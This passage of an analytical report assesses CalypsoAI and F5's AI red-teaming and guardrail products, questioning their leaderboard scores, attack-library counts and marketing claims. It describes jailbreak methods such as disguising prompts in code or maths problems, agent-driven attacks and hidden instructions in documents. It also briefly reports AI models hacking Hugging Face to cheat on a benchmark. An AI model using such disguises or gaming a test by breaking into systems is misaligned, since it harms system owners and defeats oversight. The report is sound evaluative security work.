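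Some ARS figures raise the opposite concern because they barely change. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored exactly 94.57 in every monthly table from November 2025 to June 2026, while its CASI score changed repeatedly. Attack agents that adapt to each reply would be unlikely to produce the same result to two decimal places eight times. F5 probably carried the old score forward, although each table has a new date.

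The ARS tables also have unexplained gaps. Claude Sonnet 5 led in July with 98.26 but was missing from August's top ten, where the tenth-place model scored 83.09. Either it lost more than 15 points or F5 left it out. Fable 5, the CASI leader, was also missing from the August ARS table, and its excellent CASI score doesn't show how well it would resist adaptive agents.

The leading CASI scores have since moved closer together. An autumn 2026 version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked Grok 4.7 High third with 93.31, whereas Grok 4.5 had ranked last. A newer snapshot, from November or later, lists Claude Haiku 5.5 first with 94.90, followed by Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5.2 with 93.34. First and fifth place are 1.56 points apart. Given how far scores have moved from one month to the next, a bank shouldn't choose among these five on CASI alone.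 F5 calls its scores comparative measures and advises customers to consider the exact model version, the date and the controls around the model.

### Turning findings into Defend rules

In March 2025 CalypsoAI listed an "Auto-Remediation Framework" as future work. It would generate a countermeasure as soon as Red-Team found a weakness, then look for similar weaknesses in the customer's other systems. The reports already suggested next steps, but someone had to act on them.

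F5 now advertises that AI Red Team findings can be turned into policies that AI Guardrails enforces on live traffic. Its product guide doesn't explain how much of this process is automatic, whether a person must approve each new rule, or how F5 checks that the rule leaves harmless messages alone.

A careful bank would keep a person involved. If a campaign revealed card numbers, the bank's team could write a scanner for the kind of exchange that exposed them, test it on both the successful attacks and ordinary customer questions, and start it in audit mode.

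The bank should repeat the campaign over a connection that goes through Defend, because an attack sent straight to the model would bypass the new rule. It should also include Agentic Warfare, because an agent can look for other ways to get the same card numbers. Replaying the original messages would show only that the scanner recognises attacks the team already knows about.

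## The company's claims and what outsiders said

### The size of the attack library

CalypsoAI promoted Red-Team partly by citing the size of its library of signature attacks, but its figures are hard to reconcile. In 2025 they ranged from about 10,000 prompts to "over 50,000", which CalypsoAI (2025) gave in April when it announced its success in a start-up contest.

| Date in 2025 | Source | Number of attack prompts |
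|---|---|---|
| 19 February | CalypsoAI release notes | Over 22,000 in total, including 12,000 new ones |
| 27 February | SiliconANGLE, citing the company | More than 10,000 |
| 12 March | CalypsoAI article on its methods | More than 20,000 |
| 25 March | CalypsoAI release notes | Over 32,000 in total, with 10,000 or more in each monthly pack |
| 28 April | CalypsoAI press release | Over 50,000 |
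| 25 September | CalypsoAI release notes | More than 11,500 in the October pack |

SiliconANGLE's figure was probably out of date. If 12,000 new prompts brought the total to 22,000, the library must have held about 10,000 before 19 February. The 20,000 in March looks like rounding. April's figure is harder to explain, because one more pack of 10,000 would have raised March's total to about 42,000. CalypsoAI may have released a larger pack that month, but it didn't break the number down.

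The packs accumulate in the library, but the default campaign used only the newest. A customer who kept the default settings in March 2025 therefore sent about 10,000 attacks, regardless of the total CalypsoAI advertised. Sending all 32,000 required a custom campaign. Running the older packs occasionally may be worthwhile, since a model update could bring back a weakness that the supplier had fixed.

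The October pack shows most clearly what CalypsoAI was counting. It contained 1,482 unique plain-text prompts, an average of about 26 for each of 58 intents, or harmful goals. It also had seven converters, tools that disguise a prompt. CalypsoAI didn't explain how it got 11,500 attacks from these, but one plain version and seven disguised versions of each prompt would make 11,856.

The disguised versions are worth testing because a model may refuse a plain request for help with money laundering but answer the same request when it is written in code. However, they add few new subjects. A bank's chatbot could resist all 11,500 attacks and still fail on a kind of request outside the 58 tested, such as one that only makes sense in banking.

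This also makes comparisons with competitors unreliable. CalypsoAI's *A New Pricing Standard for AI Red-Teaming* (2025) dismissed other automated tools as relying on "a few hundred static or open-source attacks". *Generative AI Defense* (Care, 2025), a market survey for the analyst firm KuppingerCole, credits the start-up Enkrypt AI with over 300 attack patterns and IBM with over 2,700 customizable tests. One pattern can produce many prompts, so 300 patterns may test as much as 10,000 prompts do. CalypsoAI counted prompts, but F5 has since blurred the distinction by advertising that F5 AI Red Team gains over 10,000 "attack patterns" a month.

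John Maddison, F5's chief product and corporate marketing officer, used a more misleading term when he said that Red-Team was "building perhaps the biggest AI CVE database out there" (quoted in Kerravala, 2025, *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI*). CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue whose entries each identify a specific flaw in specific software. A bank can look up an entry, check whether it runs the affected version and usually install a fix.

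Signature attacks don't correspond to flaws in this way. Thousands of prompts can exploit the same weakness, and a prompt that works on one model may fail on another. CalypsoAI's library is also proprietary, so the public can't search it. The counts suggest that signature attacks and CVEs are different kinds of things. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in July 2026, about five times the record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A single CalypsoAI pack had over four times as many prompts, but that doesn't mean the company had found four times as many flaws.

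CalypsoAI planned something closer to a CVE catalogue. In March 2025, it listed a threat library as future work. The library would link each attack to individual models and track attacks and weaknesses over time.

### Three hours against several weeks

When it launched Red-Team, CalypsoAI promised full results from its 22,000 attacks "in as little as three hours". That is about two attacks a second, which is plausible for software that sends many messages at once. If the bank's chatbot took five seconds to reply, Red-Team would need to run only about ten conversations at once. The model's supplier may slow the attacks by limiting how many requests a customer can send. CalypsoAI lists such limits among the errors that can affect a campaign.

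The estimates for human red-teaming are much less certain. At the launch, CalypsoAI said a typical AI red-teaming exercise took one or two full-time employees three weeks or more, or at least three to six person-weeks. In its article of 12 March, about two weeks later, it said traditional red-teaming took two to six experts four to six weeks, or 8 to 36 person-weeks. Care's profile of F5 gives a third comparison, with two hours for reports and typically four weeks for consultants. CalypsoAI cited no survey or set of past projects for either of its estimates.

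A good human team also learns what the application does, decides which failures would hurt the business and explains its findings to the developers. With Red-Team, someone at the bank still has to write the custom intents and fix the weaknesses, and should check at least some of the evaluation model's verdicts. Red-Team surely saves a lot of time sending thousands of prompts and sorting the replies, but CalypsoAI's figures don't show how much of the remaining work it can replace.

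Speed matters most if a customer can test often, and CalypsoAI offered daily, weekly or monthly attacks in its launch announcement. But in September 2025 it limited each organisation to a fixed number of reports per year, depending on its subscription. Scheduled tests stop when the allowance runs out, so a bank that wanted daily tests would have needed a subscription that covered them.

### The 12.5% fall in security scores

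In *Beyond Human Hackers* (2025), a press release for the Black Hat security conference in August, CalypsoAI announced that AI agents had replaced human hackers as the main force behind cyber threats. Its evidence was that "every leading AI model suffered a 12.5% drop" in its CASI score. The company took this as proof that agentic systems could compromise even the most hardened models.

CalypsoAI changed its test on 24 July, when it released its first attack pack made entirely by AI agents, which it described as "significantly more effective" at uncovering weaknesses. The August scores appear to be based on this pack, because the company later renamed July's pack "August" to match the leaderboard. Harder attacks would lower the scores even if the models had not changed.

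The fall in scores also cannot be credited to the agents alone. The July pack introduced a technique called Math Prompt, which disguises a harmful request as a problem in algebra, logic or set theory. People can write such prompts too, and the scores might have fallen just as far if people had written these. Scores had also dropped in the previous edition of the leaderboard, which CalypsoAI (2025) published on 7 July, before it released the first agent-made pack. A fairer test would have been to run one new pack by human researchers and another by agents against the same models in the same week.

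The 12.5% figure is odd. Models with different weaknesses are unlikely to all lose the same share of their scores, and a uniform fall would have left no model above 87.5, even one that started at 100. The press release contains no scores from before or after the fall. CalypsoAI may have meant an average.

The attacking agent was CalypsoAI's own, so its success could show that agents are good at writing attack prompts, but not that they had become the main threat. To support that larger claim, CalypsoAI would have needed to count real attacks and identify who or what had carried them out.

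According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported in late July 2026 that two of its models had hacked the model library Hugging Face without human direction while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. The models used at least three previously unknown flaws. The incident strengthens the evidence that AI agents can break into real systems and makes CalypsoAI's warning look more reasonable than it did in 2025, but it can't establish what share of attacks come from agents.

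In its April press release, CalypsoAI wrote that its agents had compromised "every major foundation model". The agents made tens of thousands of attempts, and a single success against each model would make the claim true, so it doesn't show how often any model failed. James White also called the platform a "self-healing security architecture", but the company profile at the end of the release listed automated remediation as "coming soon".

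### Second place in the Innovation Sandbox

The Innovation Sandbox contest at the RSAC Conference in San Francisco prompted that release. RSAC (2025) named ProjectDiscovery, which makes open-source tools for finding software flaws, as the winner. CalypsoAI called itself a "top-two finalist", meaning the runner-up.

Second place among more than 200 applicants was a considerable achievement, but it is weak evidence of how well the product works. The ten finalists each had three minutes to pitch and then took questions from the judges. CalypsoAI says there were also product demonstrations. Forrester analysts who watched the contest couldn't tell how much weight the judges gave to the pitch, the market size or the product itself (*RSAC Conference 2025*, 2025).

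The organiser also had a financial interest in the finalists. Crosspoint Capital Partners, which owns the conference, was to invest $5 million in each of the ten, in return for shares at a later funding round. Because the offer was the same for all of them, it gave Crosspoint no obvious reason to prefer CalypsoAI. Paladin Capital Group, an earlier investor, said that CalypsoAI "added Crosspoint Capital as an investor" that April, but this was probably the standard investment in finalists rather than a separate decision to back the company.

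### Forrester, NSFOCUS and ZK Research

Forrester, which sells research and advice to companies, gave CalypsoAI a fairly favourable mention. Its analysts described Agentic Warfare as a continuous way to evaluate the security of AI, but they were summarizing a pitch and reported no test of their own. They used the term "game-changing" only for three other finalists. A page of praise on CalypsoAI's website quotes an unnamed "Senior Analyst" at Tech Insights Magazine calling the company a "game-changer".

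Forrester was less impressed by the finalists as businesses. It said they seemed "more like glorified features and less like fully baked companies", and expected larger firms to buy most of them within 18 to 24 months. F5 announced its purchase of CalypsoAI less than five months after the contest. It then made Defend and Red-Team part of a larger security platform, which fits Forrester's remark. The products can still be useful as features, and F5's existing customers may prefer to buy them from F5.

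NSFOCUS, which also sells security products, reviewed the suite before the contest in *RSAC 2025 Innovation Sandbox*, taking much of its description from CalypsoAI's website. It praised the flexible deployment and the combination of testing, monitoring and blocking, but identified two gaps.

One criticism is that the platform offers no protection while developers prepare data and train a model. An attacker who slipped false records into the training data could change a model's behaviour before Defend processed any prompts. Red-Team might expose the resulting behaviour, but it couldn't clean the data. The criticism is sound, and it follows from CalypsoAI's decision to work at the inference layer. The company's description of its product as a "full-lifecycle platform" is therefore too broad.

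The other gap NSFOCUS identified is compliance in specialised industries such as healthcare and finance. CalypsoAI's restricted topics scanners only partly address this gap, because stopping a chatbot from recommending a mortgage is much easier than meeting all the rules on how a bank stores records or treats customers.

Zeus Kerravala of ZK Research interviewed Maddison for an article on the acquisition. Kerravala advises clients on business and technology, and doesn't disclose whether F5 is one of them. Maddison told him that F5 had examined about two dozen AI security companies, and that CalypsoAI had beaten "a leading security provider" in head-to-head deployments. Maddison didn't name the rival or the customers, and gave no results. Kerravala himself thinks the leaderboard could draw attention to F5, which few people regard as a security vendor, provided that F5 can carry out the change.

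### KuppingerCole's profile of F5

Care's survey, published in December 2025, is the most detailed outside assessment. It rates nine vendors on products, innovation and market presence, then combines the three ratings into an overall one. F5 was rated a leader in all three categories but not overall.

| Category | Leaders among the nine vendors | Was F5 a leader? |
|---|---:|---|
| Product | 7 | Yes |
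| Innovation | 8 | Yes |
| Market | 5 | Yes |
| Overall | 4 | No |

Eight of the nine companies were named innovation leaders, so the title doesn't set F5 apart from many competitors. The market rating mostly reflects F5's size, long history and existing customers, few of whom came from CalypsoAI. The overall leaders were Cisco, Enkrypt AI, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks.

Care lists as strengths the large attack library, the multi-turn attacks, the new security scores and the ready-made checks for the EU AI Act. He also likes the option of writing guardrails in ordinary language, the support for any language model, and a design that doesn't need to send data to outside cloud services. His profile then lists four "challenges":

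- Customers may need several F5 products, with complex licensing.
- Customers need to verify that the software works with products from outside F5's range.
- The software doesn't scan files in real time when users upload them to AI systems.
- Responses other than alerts need additional configuration.

The lack of file scanning could be serious for a bank whose chatbot accepts documents, because those documents could contain hidden instructions. F5 has since updated the software many times, and its links to NVIDIA's and MuleSoft's products partly address the concern about integration. A customer would need to check whether the other points still apply to the current version.

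Care based the ratings on KuppingerCole's research and the vendors' responses. He advises buyers to run a trial before choosing. His profile of F5 contains no measured detection rate. Across the market, he found that most products could detect basic prompt injection, but that attacks spread over several steps and instructions hidden in outside material remained "largely unprotected".

F5 (2025) gave a more flattering account of the survey. It reported its leadership in three of four categories and highlighted the praise, but left out the four challenges. It also altered a quotation, replacing "AWR" and "CASSI", the names Care's text gives the two scores, with the correct names, ARS and CASI. The change is harmless in itself, but buyers should read the full survey. Vendors that do well in such surveys use them for marketing, and Microsoft hosts a copy of this one on its marketing site.

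### Gartner's "leader" and the user reviews

On 25 June 2024, before the Inference Platform had its name, CalypsoAI (2024) published a piece headlined "Gartner Names CalypsoAI a Leader in Securing Generative AI Applications". Gartner is a large research firm whose rankings influence what companies buy. CalypsoAI's blog post from the same day, *Pioneering Security in the Generative AI Space* (2024), more modestly describes the company as a "Sample Vendor" in the same Gartner report. In August, CalypsoAI (2024) used the term "Sample Provider".

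A sample vendor is an example of a company that sells a certain kind of product. The term implies no ranking, so the word "leader" in the headline was misleading. According to its abstract, Gartner's *Emerging Tech* (2024) is for product leaders who want to develop guardrails, so it seems to be advice for makers of such products rather than a comparison for buyers. Both blog posts include Gartner's disclaimer that it doesn't endorse any vendor in its research, but the news item with the headline omits it.

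Gartner also runs Peer Insights, a site where users review software. Its *CalypsoAI Inference Platform* page has one rating, 4.0 out of 5, from a security specialist at a manufacturing company in September 2025. The reviewer liked the real-time monitoring but gave 3.0 for product capabilities and 3.0 for integration and deployment. The main complaint was limited customization of some rules and workflows, although CalypsoAI heavily promoted its custom scanners.

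The review site G2 has two more reviews. On *CalypsoAI Reviews & Product Details*, a cloud engineer found Observe "super useful" but wanted Red-Team to evaluate models faster, despite the promise of results within hours. The other reviewer complained about the cost. G2's *CalypsoAI Reviews* page marks both reviews as incentivized, meaning the reviewers received something in return, and dates the complaint about cost to July 2024, before the Inference Platform launched. Three reviews are too few to show what customers generally think.

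### Tests of detection and false alarms

None of these judges, analysts or reviewers reported how many attacks Defend catches or how many harmless messages it blocks. SecureIQLab's test for F5 measured only how many attacks were caught, and FAR.AI's independent test covered language models rather than Defend.

CalypsoAI tested its four EU AI Act scanners on more than 2,600 examples, including both content they should flag and content they should allow. It reported that the scanners met its "industry-leading standards" for accuracy, but did not publish their detection or false-alarm rates. The test was large enough to tell a fairly good set of scanners from a poor one. If half of the examples were harmless, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have meant about 13 mistakes, and a rate of 5% about 65.

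CalypsoAI acknowledged one false-alarm problem in a list of known issues. In March 2025, it warned that its scanner for disguised attacks could be "overly sensitive" to text in languages other than English, and advised affected customers to disable it. A bank with many Spanish-speaking customers might have had to choose between blocking some of their ordinary questions and relying on its other scanners to catch disguised attacks.
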